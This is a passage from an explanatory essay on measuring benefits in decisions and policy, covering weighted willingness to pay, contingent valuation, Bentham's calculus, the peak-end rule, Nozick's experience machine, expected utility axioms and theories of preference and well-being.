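Fleurbaey and Hammitt propose multiplying each person's willingness to pay by a weight before adding. The weight is how much an extra dollar adds to that person's well-being, multiplied by how much importance the evaluator gives to an improvement in that well-being. If an extra dollar adds five times as much to Ben's well-being as to Anna's, and the evaluator gives equal importance to improvements for either of them, the bus timetable scores 100 × 1 − 40 × 5 = −100. It now fails in dollars, as it did in hours. With suitable weights, the choice of numeraire no longer affects the result.

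The weights have to depend on people's circumstances. Suppose the job scores measure well-being on a scale common to Anna and Ben. An extra dollar then adds 2 points in the job with two days off and 4 points in the job with four. If the employer weights each sum by what a dollar adds in the job that person moves into, Anna's $100 and Ben's $50 each count for 200 points. The swap scores zero in both directions, which seems right when two people with the same tastes change places. Permanently giving Ben double weight would not work, because the first swap would score 100 − 100 = 0 but the swap back would score 200 − 50 = 150.

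*A Better Calculus for Regulators* (Adler 2017) defends a related approach, which estimates each person's well-being directly and ranks policies by the resulting pattern of well-being. Adler favors this approach because an extra $10,000 adds less to a millionaire's well-being than to that of someone on an average income. An evaluator can either add up everyone's well-being or give extra weight to people who have little of it.

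When Adler wrote, the British Treasury generally told officials to use weights in its manual, the Green Book. By 2024, Fleurbaey and Hammitt could also cite a newly revised American circular that allowed them. But in January 2025, President Trump ordered the US budget office to withdraw that revision and return to the 2003 version.

Fleurbaey and Hammitt insist that no weights are free of value judgements, and that equal weights express a controversial one. Nyborg prefers weighted totals to unweighted ones if governments use the total to decide, but she notes that a weighted total is useful only to people who share the judgement behind the weights. She often prefers a list of consequences, each in whatever unit makes it clearest, without a total. It is also good practice for an adviser helping a couple decide whether to move house to show what each partner would gain and lose before he adds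 anything up. Otherwise, he would be judging whose evenings matter more without telling them.

There is also a good argument for leaving willingness to pay unweighted when people pay for what they get. In *Moral Commitments in Cost-Benefit Analysis*, the law professors Posner and Sunstein (2017) point out that poor people spend less on safety devices because they have more pressing uses for the money, such as school supplies. A rule that makes them buy more safety than they want may leave them worse off. Unweighted willingness to pay is the right guide to whether a poor family should buy a $200 smoke alarm, but not to whether a fire station should go in their district or a richer one, which depends on whose loss is greater.

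### What the market analogy leaves out

Economists can learn what people will pay for toothpaste from market sales. Nobody sells the survival of a species, so those who want a figure for it often use contingent valuation, a survey method in which they ask people what they would pay for it if they could. Sen thinks the analogy with shopping fails here.

He imagines being asked what he would pay to bring back all the creatures that died in the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, and answering $20. Taken literally, the answer means he would pay $20 if his payment alone undid the whole disaster. He doubts that a practical person could take that seriously, and adds that if he did believe his $20 could do it, nobody should attach much importance to what he thinks.

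People may instead be stating how much they would contribute to a joint effort. That is easier to believe, but it makes their answers depend on what they expect others to do. What Sen pays for toothpaste doesn't depend on what his neighbour pays, but his contribution to saving a coastline might rise if others were contributing, because the effort could then succeed, or fall, because they could manage without him. Unless the survey describes what everyone else will do, two people who care equally about the coast may give very different figures.

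Sen also cites a survey in which people would pay about the same to save 2,000 migratory birds as to save 20,000 or 200,000. Equal sums would make sense if people were paying for the survival of an endangered species, but this species was not threatened, so the answers look inconsistent. Sen is reluctant to call them irrational before finding out what people thought they were doing. Respondents may, for instance, have named a sum they thought decent to give to a good cause, in which case dividing it by the number of birds would not give the value of a bird.

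His remedy is to describe the actual alternatives, including who will do what and who will pay, and to ask people which they prefer. Markets are efficient partly because shoppers need to know so little, so someone can buy toothpaste without asking what anyone else is buying. To judge a plan for a coastline, she needs to know what other people will do and pay.

Willingness to pay is still useful for a great many private choices. Sen accepts that when a person can have either of two things and nobody else is affected, it is wasteful to give her the one she would pay much less for.

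### Paying for a moral commitment

Many people also care about things that will never affect their health or finances. Posner and Sunstein argue that a cost-benefit calculation can include these concerns, and that American regulators are wrong to leave them out. They imagine a man named Sam who gives $1,000 a year to a charity that protects dolphins from fishing nets. Sam suffers when he hears of dolphins dying in nets. They argue that this suffering is a loss of welfare like any other, and that his willingness to pay is the best available measure of it.

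Regulators have sometimes counted what people would pay to prevent harm to others. For a rule to reduce rape in prisons, they drew on a survey which found that Americans outside prison would pay over $300,000 to prevent a single case. Posner and Sunstein argue persuasively that the distress of people who care should not count as zero. They do not claim that such figures cover everything that matters. The harm to the victim, whether a prisoner or a dolphin, is separate and usually matters more.

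Sam's payment is a poor measure of his distress. Suppose he would pay only $50 for a pill that made him stop minding about dolphins. Then most of his $1,000 is for the dolphins rather than his own peace of mind, and counting all of it as his welfare loss exaggerates that loss twentyfold. If the analyst also counts the dolphins' welfare separately, she may count part of it twice.

Posner and Sunstein recognise an extreme version of this problem, in which someone pays to protect dolphins on principle but feels nothing when the dolphins die. They would exclude that person's payment because no welfare is lost. They suspect that such people are unusual, but no one can tell from the payment alone whether it came from Sam or from such a person. Posner had raised the difficulty years earlier. Sen credits him with the point that if people pay out of commitment and expect no benefit, the sum of their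 payments can't easily be read as their total benefit.

The exclusion also shows that Posner and Sunstein want to measure how well off people are. A person who asks an adviser to help her act on what she values would want her payment on principle to count, whether or not she would grieve over the dolphins. For her, $1,000 is a fair measure of what she would give up for them, though it would be a mistake to describe it as a gain in her own well-being.

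Posner and Sunstein's method needs limits, because people would also pay to ban same-sex marriage or other people's religious practices, and would suffer if they didn't get their way. The two exclude commitments that conflict with the Constitution or with statutes, and allow that some may wish to count only commitments that concern harm to others. These limits are reasonable but come from law and political philosophy, and an analyst couldn't derive them from the dollar amounts.

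The figures are also doubtful when surveys ask about one cause at a time. If the average American would pay $5 a year to protect fish in the Atlantic, the national total exceeds $1 billion. But people would probably give the same answer for each of a thousand other good causes, and nobody believes the average American would spend $5,000 a year on all of them. Posner and Sunstein, who raise this problem themselves, put median household income at about $56,000 and the median donation to charity at about $2,520. Someone working out her own priorities can avoid this problem by deciding how much she will give in a year and then dividing it among the causes.

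The philosopher Railton (1990) argues in *Benefit-Cost Analysis As A Source Of Information About Welfare* that policy makers need to know what justice requires as well as how much people care about justice as they see it. Better surveys would help only with the second question, and answering it doesn't settle the first. The same is true in private life. A woman with a job offer from a weapons manufacturer may work out that she would give up $5,000 a year to avoid the discomfort of working there. If the job pays $8,000 a year more than her present one, she comes out $3,000 ahead, but she still has to decide whether the work is wrong.

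## Measuring in experience: pleasure and satisfaction with life

The woman with the weapons job would give up $5,000 a year to avoid her discomfort, but that figure depends on her salary as well as on how bad the discomfort is. A more direct approach is to leave money out and measure how her days would feel. The philosopher Jeremy Bentham described a way to do this in *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789).

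### Bentham's calculus

Bentham names four things that affect the value of a pleasure or pain to the person who has it: its intensity, its duration, how certain it is, and how soon it will come. He adds two more for judging the act that produces it. Fecundity is the chance that more feelings of the same kind will follow, and purity is the chance that feelings of the opposite kind will not. A seventh, extent, is the number of people affected.

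To judge an act, Bentham adds up the pleasures it gives one person, both at first and later on, and subtracts the pains. He does the same for everyone else affected and combines the results. He doesn't say how to turn the dimensions of a pleasure or pain into a single number, but multiplying them is the natural way. Suppose a woman is deciding whether to go to a concert on a weeknight. She rates each feeling from −10 to 10, then multiplies the rating by the hours the feeling would last and the chance that it would happen. She can ignore nearness because all the feelings would come within a day or so.

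| Feeling | Intensity | Hours | Chance | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enjoying the music | 4 | 3 | 75% | 9 |
| Queuing in the rain | −2 | 0.5 | 100% | −1 |
| Talking about it the next day | 2 | 1 | 75% | 1.5 |
| Tiredness at work | −1 | 8 | 50% | −4 |

The total is 5.5, so the concert would do her more good than harm. Bentham's steps score one act at a time, so she has to repeat them for the alternative before she can choose. Three hours at home with a book, at an intensity of 2, would total 6. If going to the concert also meant waking her flatmate, who would then lie awake for an hour at −3, the concert's total would fall to 2.5.

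Bentham didn't expect anyone to go through all this before every decision, only to keep it in mind. He thought people already reasoned this way about property. Land is worth more to a buyer who will have it for longer, sooner, or with greater certainty. He says its price leaves out the intensity of the pleasure because that depends on how each owner uses the land. His chapter gives no way to measure intensity, and many later economists concluded that nobody could.

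### From moments to a total

In *Back to Bentham?*, Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997) disagree with those economists. They distinguish decision utility, the weight an outcome has in a person's choices, from experienced utility, which is how good or bad it feels. Their example is a man with profound amnesia who owns two toasters, one of which gives him an electric shock. By the next morning he has forgotten the shock, so he doesn't care which toaster he uses. An economist who studied only his choices would conclude the toasters were equally good for him.

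Kahneman and colleagues think that people can report how they feel from moment to moment, much as they can report how warm their hands are. Both scales have a recognisable neutral point, "neither pleasant nor unpleasant" in one case and "neither hot nor cold" in the other. An experimenter can plot the reports over time and take the area between the curve and the neutral line, subtracting any area below the line:

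total utility = ∫ u(t) dt

where u(t) is how the person feels at time t. Ten minutes at 6 then count for as much as thirty minutes at 2.

They derive this kind of sum from three conditions. Adding a neutral stretch of time leaves the total unchanged. Making a moment feel better never lowers the total. Replacing one stretch with a better one raises the total, whatever comes before or after. Anyone who accepts these conditions must add up moments, but may have to rescale the ratings first, because a feeling rated 6 may not be three times as good as one rated 2. The formula above also requires equal steps on the scale to stand for equal differences in feeling.

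The condition about replacing stretches is the easiest to doubt. A strenuous walk is more welcome after a morning at a desk than after a morning of tennis. Kahneman and colleagues reply that the tennis changes how the walk feels, so the ratings already reflect this. That seems right about tiredness, but their account also implies that a holiday that starts badly and ends well is worth exactly as much as one with the same feelings in reverse order. Someone who cares how things turn out, not only how they feel, could reasonably disagree.

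They also depart from Bentham by giving a moment the same weight whenever it occurs. Giving more weight to nearer pleasures would favour acts that bring immediate benefits and long-term harm, including many self-destructive habits.

### When memory and experience disagree

People deciding whether to repeat an experience usually rely on their memory of it. In 1993, Kahneman and colleagues tested how well this works. Each participant held one hand in painfully cold water, at 14°C, for 60 seconds. In a separate trial, they did the same with the other hand, then kept it in for 30 more seconds while the experimenter secretly warmed the water to 15°C. The participants then chose which trial to repeat. The longer trial involved the same pain as the shorter one plus half a minute of milder pain, yet 69% of the 32 participants chose it. So did 65% of another 37 people in a second run.

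Kahneman and colleagues explain this with the peak-end rule, under which people judge an episode by averaging its most intense moment with its last moments, and largely ignore how long it lasted. The 21 people who clearly felt the pain ease reported an average of 8.5 after 60 seconds and 4.4 after 90, on a scale from 0 to 14. If 8.5 was also the peak, the rule gives the short trial 8.5 and the long one about 6.5. Seventeen of these 21 chose the long trial, compared with five of the 11 whose pain didn't clearly ease.

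The same thing happened in hospital with 682 colonoscopy patients. For a randomly chosen half, doctors left the instrument in place for about an extra minute at the end, and those patients remembered the procedure as less unpleasant.

When people compared written descriptions of a long and a short cold-water trial side by side, they almost always preferred the short one. So the participants' choice of the longer trial looks like a mistake rather than a sign that they cared more about a good memory than about half a minute of discomfort. The extra minute in hospital is less clearly a mistake, since a patient with a less unpleasant memory may be more willing to have the next examination.

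Kahneman and colleagues warn that these episodes were short, the participants were passive, and no episode mixed pleasure with pain, so the rule may not describe how someone remembers a year in a job. As a precaution, they suggest asking people separately how long an episode lasted and how it felt on average. They also say their method applies only once someone has judged that experience is what matters in the case.

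### Choosing the less happy option

That judgement is often disputable. For *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?* (2012), Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues put hypothetical choices to 2,699 people: 1,066 patients in a doctor's waiting room in Denver, 1,000 American adults by telephone, and 633 students at Cornell University. One choice was between a job paying $80,000 a year that allowed seven and a half hours' sleep and one paying $140,000 that allowed six. Most respondents said which option they would choose and which would make them happier, but some answered only one of these questions.

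Respondents said they would choose the option they expected to make them happier 83% of the time. The two answers matched most often for a choice between an apple and an orange, where only 5% of the students who expected a difference in happiness chose the fruit they expected to enjoy less. They matched least often for a choice between following a passion and following a practical career. Among students who expected a difference in happiness there, 35% would have taken the practical career although they expected following their passion to make them happier, and 3% would have done the reverse.

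Benjamin and colleagues also asked the students to compare the options on 11 other aspects of life. The students' own happiness was by far the best predictor of what they would choose, followed by a sense of purpose, control over their lives, their family's happiness and social status. Happiness alone explained 38% of the variation in choices overall, and adding the 11 other aspects raised this to just 41%. In the career question, adding them raised it from 24% to 37%. Predicted happiness therefore works well as a yardstick for choosing fruit, but much less well for the decisions a person is most likely to want to calculate carefully.

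Some of these students may have been making a mistake. In all seven scenarios that offered more money, respondents leaned further towards the money when choosing than when predicting which option would make them happier. Some psychologists think people give too much weight to things that are easy to count, like income. Only 7% of the students said that any mismatch between their choices and predictions was an error, although 23% thought they might regret one. But people are poor judges of their own biases, so these figures don't establish whether the students gave money too much weight. Students who explained that they were giving up some of their own happiness for their family's seem less likely to have been mistaken.

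The study has other limits. The choices were hypothetical, and respondents predicted their happiness rather than reporting it. Asking the same person both questions also seems to have exaggerated the difference between what people chose and what they expected to make them happier. The share choosing an option and the share expecting it to make them happier differed by an average of 10.8 percentage points when the same people answered both questions, and by 7.4 when different people answered each.

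The wording of the happiness question mattered too. Among the Denver patients, 11% of answers conflicted with choices when the question was about satisfaction with life, compared with 17% when it was about happiness. Satisfaction is a judgement about one's life as a whole, while momentary feeling is how one feels from hour to hour. A junior doctor on night shifts may feel wretched for most of the week and still be satisfied with her life, because she is becoming the doctor she wanted to be. A satisfaction score can therefore reflect purpose or achievement that an hourly record of her mood would miss, which probably helps to explain why satisfaction comes closer to what people would choose. But satisfaction scores are far too coarse for valuing everyday purchases, since buying a quilt has no noticeable effect on anyone's satisfaction with life.

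### The experience machine

The philosopher Robert Nozick argued in 1974 that people care about more than how their lives feel. He imagined a machine that could give a person any experience she wanted, such as writing a great novel or making a friend, while she floated in a tank with electrodes attached to her brain. In his 1989 version, she enters the machine for the rest of her life and forgets that she entered it. Other people can use such machines too, so nobody needs her to stay outside.

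If she cared only about feelings, she should plug into the experience machine, but most people say they wouldn't. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, the argument works best as an inference to the best explanation, which is that so many people refuse because living in contact with reality is good in itself. A calculation made on someone's behalf doesn't need to establish that. If she cares about really writing the novel, the calculation should include that, even if philosophers never agree on whether it makes her better off.

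But her refusal may not even show that she cares about reality. People often prefer whatever they already have, and in Nozick's story they already have real lives. To test this explanation, the philosopher Felipe De Brigard reversed the story in 2010. He told students that their lives so far had been a machine's simulation and asked whether they wanted to leave. When real life meant a maximum-security prison, 87% chose to stay in the machine. When it meant being a multimillionaire artist in Monaco, 50% still did. If contact with reality mattered greatly to them, more should have left for Monaco. But each group had only 24 students, and leaving might also have meant losing everyone they knew. In *Reality Doesn't Matter*, De Brigard (2025) still points to attachment to the status quo, and adds that people may refuse the machine because they dislike risk.

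The philosopher Dan Weijers objected that De Brigard's reversal makes the machine the status quo, so the same bias now favours staying in it. In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (2013), he tried to remove the bias by asking about a stranger who had spent half his life in a machine and half in reality. Nearly all the stranger's most enjoyable experiences had come from the machine. Of 82 people, 54.5% said the machine was the best choice for him, whereas 16% of another 79 said they would enter Nozick's original machine.

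Weijers changed several things at once between those two stories. *Experience Machine Experiments* (Weijers 2018), the slides for a later talk, separates their effects. Of the difference, 16 percentage points came from removing distracting details, 12 from having people choose for a stranger, and 12 from dividing the stranger's past equally between the machine and reality. Even if we attribute the last two effects entirely to a preference for the status quo, that preference explains 24 of about 40 points.

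Rowland (2017) makes a more serious objection in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*. Weijers's machine offered a far more enjoyable life than reality, so people could recommend it and still value reality, just less than a great deal of extra pleasure. Rowland made the two lives equally happy and found that 73 of 81 people chose the real one. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy criticises him for not letting them answer that the lives were equally good. But he had asked them to explain their choices, and only one of the 73 said that the choice made no difference.

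Rowland's result shows that reality matters to most people, though perhaps not much. Someone who is almost sure that only pleasure matters would still choose the real life when the pleasures are equal, because she gives up no pleasure by doing so and reality might matter too. Weijers's newer surveys suggest that much of what people want from reality is the company of particular people. When he asked 140 Americans to imagine being offered a more enjoyable life in a machine, 42% thought it best to accept. In a second survey, he asked 101 people to imagine that their family and friends had all gone into machines of their own, and 68% thought it best to accept.

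### Enjoying a bargain

By this measure, if Thaler's friend enjoyed getting $150 off her king-size quilt, her enjoyment was a benefit. The size of that benefit is the pleasure she felt, not the transaction utility calculated from the prices.

The double cost the same as the king, so we can leave money out of the comparison. Suppose the king's larger discount gave her 15 extra points of pleasure, on the scale of the concert example, through the thrill in the shop and the fun of telling her friends. Suppose she also spends a minute every morning straightening the overhanging quilt, at an intensity of −1. After 900 mornings, or about two and a half years, the straightening has cancelled out the 15 points, and from then on she would have been better off with the double. She may never notice, because no single morning is bad enough to remember.

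At the till, she is likely to overestimate how long the thrill will last. Kahneman and Sugden (2005) argue in *Experienced utility as a standard of policy evaluation* that people underestimate how much they will get used to a change and exaggerate the importance of whatever they are focusing on. In the shop, she is focusing on the discount. But she may also get used to the overhang, in which case she could lose fewer than 15 points over the 900 mornings.

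Suppose she learns a month later that the shop had never sold the king for $300. She may be angry for an hour, at −3, which leaves 12 of the 15 points, because she can't lose the pleasure she has already had. If she never finds out, a fake discount is worth exactly as much to her as a real one, and she might have gained even more if the shop had printed $600 on the label.

The philosopher Shelly Kagan described a similar case, in which a businessman is happy because he believes that his family loves him and his colleagues respect him, when they are deceiving him for their own gain. Most people think that his life would be better if the love and respect were real, even though it would feel the same. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer suspect that people prefer a real life to one that feels identical inside an experience machine partly on moral grounds, because the real life also does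 something for the world. Moral feelings may affect the reaction to Kagan's case too, but if the businessman wanted to be loved, and not just to feel loved, he still hasn't got what he wanted.

Whether the false price matters therefore depends on what Thaler's friend enjoyed. If she likes hunting through sales as a game, she had her fun, and the false price hardly matters. If she was pleased because she thought she had got a $300 quilt for $150, her pleasure was real but came from a false belief, and she would be wrong to count it as evidence that she had got what she wanted.

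The difference matters in practice if a friend discovers the false price and wonders whether to tell her. Bentham's method gives the friend some reason to tell her, because if she keeps trusting the shop's labels, she may buy more things that bring her little pleasure. But if she has moved abroad and will never shop there again, the news can only spoil a happy memory, and a friend who counted only feelings would keep quiet. If she would want to know anyway, she cares whether the bargain was real as well as how it felt.

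## Measuring in preferences: what a utility function says and leaves out

Thaler's friend may want to know the truth about her quilt even if it would only spoil a happy memory. A measure of her preferences can include that wish, unlike a measure of her feelings, because she can rank outcomes that she will never feel. But a calculation also requires knowing how much she prefers one outcome to another. In *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern found a way to work this out from choices between gambles.

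### From a ranking to a scale

They started from axioms, which are conditions on a person's preferences among gambles. A guaranteed prize counts as a gamble with one outcome. Modern versions usually have four axioms. Two of them, completeness and transitivity, are the same as for any ranking, except that the person must now rank gambles as well as prizes.

Continuity requires that if a person prefers A to B and B to C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good to her as getting B for certain. This rules out outcomes that are infinitely better or worse than others. People do cross a busy road to save a dollar, though they may feel that nothing could justify risking their lives for one.

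Independence requires that if she prefers A to B, she also prefers a chance of A to the same chance of B when both gambles otherwise give the same thing. If she prefers a bicycle to a camera, she must prefer a coin toss between a bicycle and an umbrella to one between a camera and an umbrella. If the coin lands one way, she gets the umbrella from either gamble, and if it lands the other way, she would rather have the bicycle.

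Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that if her preferences satisfy the axioms, there are numbers for the prizes such that she always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility:

expected utility = (chance of prize 1 × its utility) + (chance of prize 2 × its utility) + …

Conversely, anyone who ranks gambles in this way satisfies the axioms.

An analyst can find the numbers with a procedure called the standard gamble. Suppose a woman prefers a holiday to a bicycle, and a bicycle to nothing. He offers her either the bicycle for certain or a 50% chance of the holiday, with nothing otherwise. *Utilities*, a chapter of an online textbook, has the analyst raise the chance of the holiday if she takes the bicycle, and lower it if she takes the gamble, until she is indifferent between the two. If she is indifferent at 60%, and the holiday has a utility of 1 and nothing has a utility of 0,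 then the bicycle must have a utility of 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6.

He can now work out her preferences between gambles she has never considered, such as a 70% chance of the bicycle and a 40% chance of the holiday. The bicycle is as good to her as a 60% chance of the holiday, so by independence a 70% chance of the bicycle is as good as a 42% chance of the holiday (0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42). She should therefore take the chance of the bicycle. The proof of the theorem works in a similar way, by turning every gamble into a single chance of the best prize. A utility function lets us derive a person's answers to complicated questions from their answers to simple ones.

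### What the 0.6 means

The analyst chose 0 and 1 for convenience. If he had assigned a utility of 20 to getting nothing and 120 to the holiday, the bicycle's utility would have been 80, and every choice between gambles would have been the same. The zero and the unit are as arbitrary as those of the Celsius and Fahrenheit scales.

On both scales, the step from the bicycle to the holiday is two-thirds as big as the step from nothing to the bicycle (0.4 ÷ 0.6, or 40 ÷ 60), so comparing the sizes of steps is meaningful. But the bicycle has 60% of the holiday's utility on one scale and 67% on the other, so saying that she values it 60% as much is meaningful only if everyone has agreed to measure from having nothing. *Utilities* uses such percentages to explain its own example, which is safe only because the worst option there has a utility of zero.

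The numbers can't show whether one person gains more than another. In the same chapter, Alice and Bob each choose among books, and each is indifferent between a middling book and a 75% chance of the favourite. On a scale from 0 to 4, the middling book scores 3 for both. But Bob may find all the books miserable and his favourite only the least bad. Adding his 3 to Alice's would be as wrong as adding Anna's dollars to Ben's without knowing what a dollar meant to each.

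The 0.6 also reflects her attitude to risk. She may have held out for a 60% chance because she likes the bicycle more than half as much as the holiday, or because she hates the thought of ending up with nothing. Suppose she says that moving from nothing to the bicycle would be as big an improvement as moving from the bicycle to the holiday. By that judgement the bicycle should get 0.5, and the other 0.1 would come from her dislike of the gamble. The 0.6 is the right figure for choosing between gambles, but 0.5 may be better for adding up benefits that she is sure to get. Economists have argued since the 1950s about whether the gaps between von Neumann and Morgenstern's numbers measure strength of preference.

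### A consistent bargain hunter

The shopper who cares only about the size of discounts also satisfies all four axioms if she always chooses the option with the largest average discount. Her utilities are 50, 100 and 150 for the double, queen and king, and 0 for going home without a quilt. She is indifferent between the queen for certain and a coin toss between the double and the king, since both average $100 off.

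Suppose that the utilities of Thaler's friend are the invented dollar values 40, 20 and −10. Putting each shopper's worst quilt at 0 and her best at 1 gives these results:

| Quilt | Bargain hunter | Thaler's friend |
|---|---|---|
| Double | 0 | 1 |
| Queen | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| King | 1 | 0 |

An analyst with only these columns could not tell which shopper was using the wrong yardstick, because both are equally consistent. In *Subjective total comparative evaluations* (2023), the philosopher Daniel Hausman writes that people who consistently seek their own pain and suffering could satisfy the axioms for rankings as easily as people who pursue their own interests. This remains true when axioms for gambles are added. To rule such people out, economists add assumptions about what people prefer, such as that they prefer more goods to fewer.

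Philosophers often defend the axioms by pointing out that a person with circular preferences would pay a little for each swap and end up with what she started with, but less money. Nobody can exploit the bargain hunter this way, but a shop can take as much of her money as it likes by printing higher prices on its labels. She doesn't count this as a loss, so by her own measure she has done nothing wrong.

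Showing that she is making a mistake requires evidence about her that the axioms don't provide. If she complains about her bank balance a month later, she evidently cared about more than discounts, and the figures 50, 100 and 150 described only how she behaved in the shop. But if she understands what she is doing and never regrets it, nobody can correct her on grounds of consistency.

### Deciding which differences count

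The economist Mark Machina described a mother who has one treat and two children. She doesn't mind which child gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than give it to either child outright. Her preference violates the independence axiom, which implies that a coin toss between two equally good prizes is no better than either prize. Yet she seems sensible. One way to defend her is to say that a child getting the treat after a fair toss is a different outcome from the same child getting it because the mother picked him.

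The philosopher John Broome noticed a danger in this kind of defence. Filipović (2024), in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, describes Broome's example of Maurice, who prefers staying at home to visiting Rome because cities bore him, and prefers Rome to mountaineering because mountains frighten him. But he prefers mountaineering to staying at home, because it would be cowardly to stay at home when he could be climbing. Going to Rome instead seems to him cultured, not cowardly. His preferences go in a circle, but he has a reason for each.

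The circle disappears if staying at home after turning down the mountains is a different outcome from staying at home after turning down Rome. Maurice then ranks staying at home without cowardice above Rome, Rome above the mountains, and the mountains above staying at home as a coward.

But anyone's preferences can be made consistent by redescribing the outcomes this way. Filipović imagines an investor, Herb, who wants only a high return. Yet he prefers Fiat shares to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen and Volkswagen to Fiat, just because he has strong feelings about certain pairings. If "Fiat when the alternative is Volkswagen" and "Fiat when the alternative is Renault" are different outcomes, Herb is consistent too. If every difference between outcomes is allowed to count, transitivity rules out no set of preferences, and we learn nothing by proving that someone satisfies it.

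Broome concluded that consistency means something only once we have decided which differences between outcomes can justify a preference. If no difference between two outcomes justifies a preference, a rational person must be indifferent between them. Deciding which differences count requires a judgement about what is worth caring about, which many decision theorists had hoped to avoid.

The same question arises with the man on the beach who would buy a $2 beer from the hotel but not from the grocery. His choices are inconsistent if both outcomes are described as "a cold beer and $2 less", but not if one of them includes being overcharged by a grocery. Whether Thaler's transaction utility is a mistake or a legitimate preference therefore depends on how the analyst describes what the drinker gets.

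Broome's rule is hard to apply, as Filipović shows by altering the story. Suppose Maurice would spend his time at home watching a documentary about mountains, and would feel silly doing so after refusing to climb one. To know whether feeling silly justifies his preference, we must know whether it makes staying at home worse. But to know that, we must already have decided whether he can reasonably treat the two evenings as different. Filipović would rather keep the descriptions simple and accept that rationality does not always require transitivity. On that view, transitivity could apply to Herb's investments but not to Maurice's holidays.

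An adviser has an easier task than Broome because he needs to know only which differences matter to his client. He can point out to the man on the beach that acting on his resentment of the grocery means going without a beer he would enjoy, and ask whether he still wants to.

### Choosing against one's own interest

Economists often treat the option a person prefers as better for her. Sen (1977) attacked this habit in *Rational Fools*, targeting the economist F. Y. Edgeworth's claim that "every agent is actuated only by self interest". Sen distinguished two ways of caring about others. If hearing about torture makes someone feel ill, she acts from sympathy when she tries to stop it, since stopping it will also make her feel better. If it doesn't make her feel worse off but she thinks torture is wrong and is ready to do something about it, she acts from commitment.

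He illustrated the difference with two boys who find a large apple and a small one. The first boy tells the second to choose, and the second takes the large apple. When the first boy complains that this was unfair, the second asks which he would have taken. The first says the small one, and the second replies that he has nothing to complain about, because he got it. If the first boy would have taken the small apple out of sympathy, because he enjoyed seeing his friend with the large one, he has lost nothing. His anger suggests that he would have taken it because he thought it was the decent thing to do, and that he would have liked the large one better.

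Posner and Sunstein's Sam gives to a dolphin charity at least partly from sympathy, while a donor who feels nothing when dolphins die but gives on principle acts from commitment.

Sen objected that economists give a person one ranking and expect it to describe her interests, her choices and her view of what ought to happen. He thought a theory of behaviour needed more structure, and *Rational Fools* proposes "meta-rankings", which rank a person's possible preference orderings. For example, a smoker may prefer having a cigarette to going without, and also wish she had a non-smoker's preferences. Lenman (2000), in *Preferences in their Place*, cites the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's example of a heroin addict who desperately wants his next fix but doesn't value it at all. A utility function based on what the addict buys would give the fix a very high number.

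Hausman agrees that people often choose against their own interests but thinks Sen misdescribed preferences. Sen had written that the word "preference" can naturally mean either what makes a person better off or what she chooses. Hausman rejects both meanings. A voter can prefer that the Republicans win the Senate while rightly believing that a Democratic majority would be better for her, so preferring something is different from expecting to benefit from it. Preferring something is also different from choosing it, because choices depend on beliefs as well. If Thaler's friend buys the king because she wrongly thinks the double has sold out, her purchase doesn't show that she prefers the king.

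For Hausman, a preference is a total comparative evaluation, a comparison of two options in terms of everything the person considers relevant to the choice. That includes her moral commitments, since otherwise her preferences would not determine what she does. The boy who would have taken the small apple did prefer taking it, all things considered, even though he would have enjoyed it less.

This meaning suits a calculation about what a person values, but utilities in this sense don't measure her well-being. The woman with the offer from a weapons manufacturer would come out $3,000 a year ahead by taking the job, after allowing for her discomfort. If she turns it down because she thinks the work is wrong, refusing has the higher utility for her. An adviser who told her that refusing had therefore made her better off would be misinterpreting the number, and she might reasonably reply that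 she had made a sacrifice.

Some philosophers doubt that economists need Hausman's definition. Erik Angner argues in *What Preferences Really Are* (2018) that economics can do without an explicit definition of preference. Thoma argues in *Reply to Hausman* (2023) that the best explanations of a choice often involve partial evaluations of aspects of an option rather than total evaluations of it.

A person making a decision also starts with partial evaluations. Hausman himself says that a complete and transitive ranking of complicated alternatives would be "a remarkable intellectual achievement". Someone who has such a ranking has already weighed everything. The woman deciding about the job can't start from her total evaluation, because she is still trying to form it. She can say only that she likes the salary and the short commute, and that she is uneasy about what the factory makes.

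Lenman adds that people seldom think about their preferences when making a decision. In his example, Vito considers sending his mother chocolates because they would please her, not because sending them would satisfy a desire of his. An adviser will learn more by asking Vito why he prefers to send them than by asking how strongly he prefers it, because his reason for sending them depends on his mother still liking chocolate.

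### Informed preferences

Vito's mistake about his mother suggests counting only the preferences people would have if they knew the facts. The economist John Harsanyi distinguished the preferences a person shows in her behaviour from her "true" preferences, those she would have if she had all the relevant information, reasoned with the greatest care and were in a good state of mind for choosing. The philosopher James Griffin, in his 1986 book *Well-Being*, tied a person's good to the desires she would form if she appreciated what their objects were really like.

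Railton added a refinement in the same year, asking what a fully informed version of a person would want their actual, less informed self to want. His example is a traveller named Lonnie, who feels ill and longs for a glass of milk because it would remind him of home. Lonnie doesn't know that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want his actual self to drink clear fluids. The refinement helps because a fully informed person has different needs. Someone who knew everything would not need a guidebook, but he would still want his ignorant self to buy one.

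Information corrects many shopping mistakes. If Thaler's friend had known that the king-size quilt would hang over the sides of her bed every morning, or that the shop had never sold it for $300, she might have bought the double. But this information would not change the choice of a bargain hunter who already knows it and still wants the largest discount.

It is also hard to say how much information a person should have. A hostess who knew in vivid detail what goes on inside her guests' stomachs might no longer want to give dinner parties, but that is no reason to think she would be better off without the parties. The information would distort her preferences even though it is true. One could exclude information that merely disgusts or depresses her, but deciding what to exclude again requires a judgement about what is good for her.

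The philosophers David Sobel and Connie Rosati raised a related problem in the 1990s. To compare two careers, a person might have to know what it is like to live each of them. But living as a nun may change how a gambler's life looks to her, and vice versa, so nobody could fully appreciate both at once. She also can't consult a fully informed version of herself, and an adviser who tries to work out what she would want if she knew more may instead describe what he would want in her place.

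Even a well-informed preference may have nothing to do with a person's own welfare. Derek Parfit imagined meeting a stranger on a train, learning that the stranger had a serious disease, and strongly wanting him to recover. They never meet again. If the stranger recovers, Parfit's desire is fulfilled, but Parfit's own life is no better. A theory of welfare has to exclude such desires somehow, but a calculation of what Parfit values should include this one, since he might well have paid something to help the stranger.

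### Goods on a list

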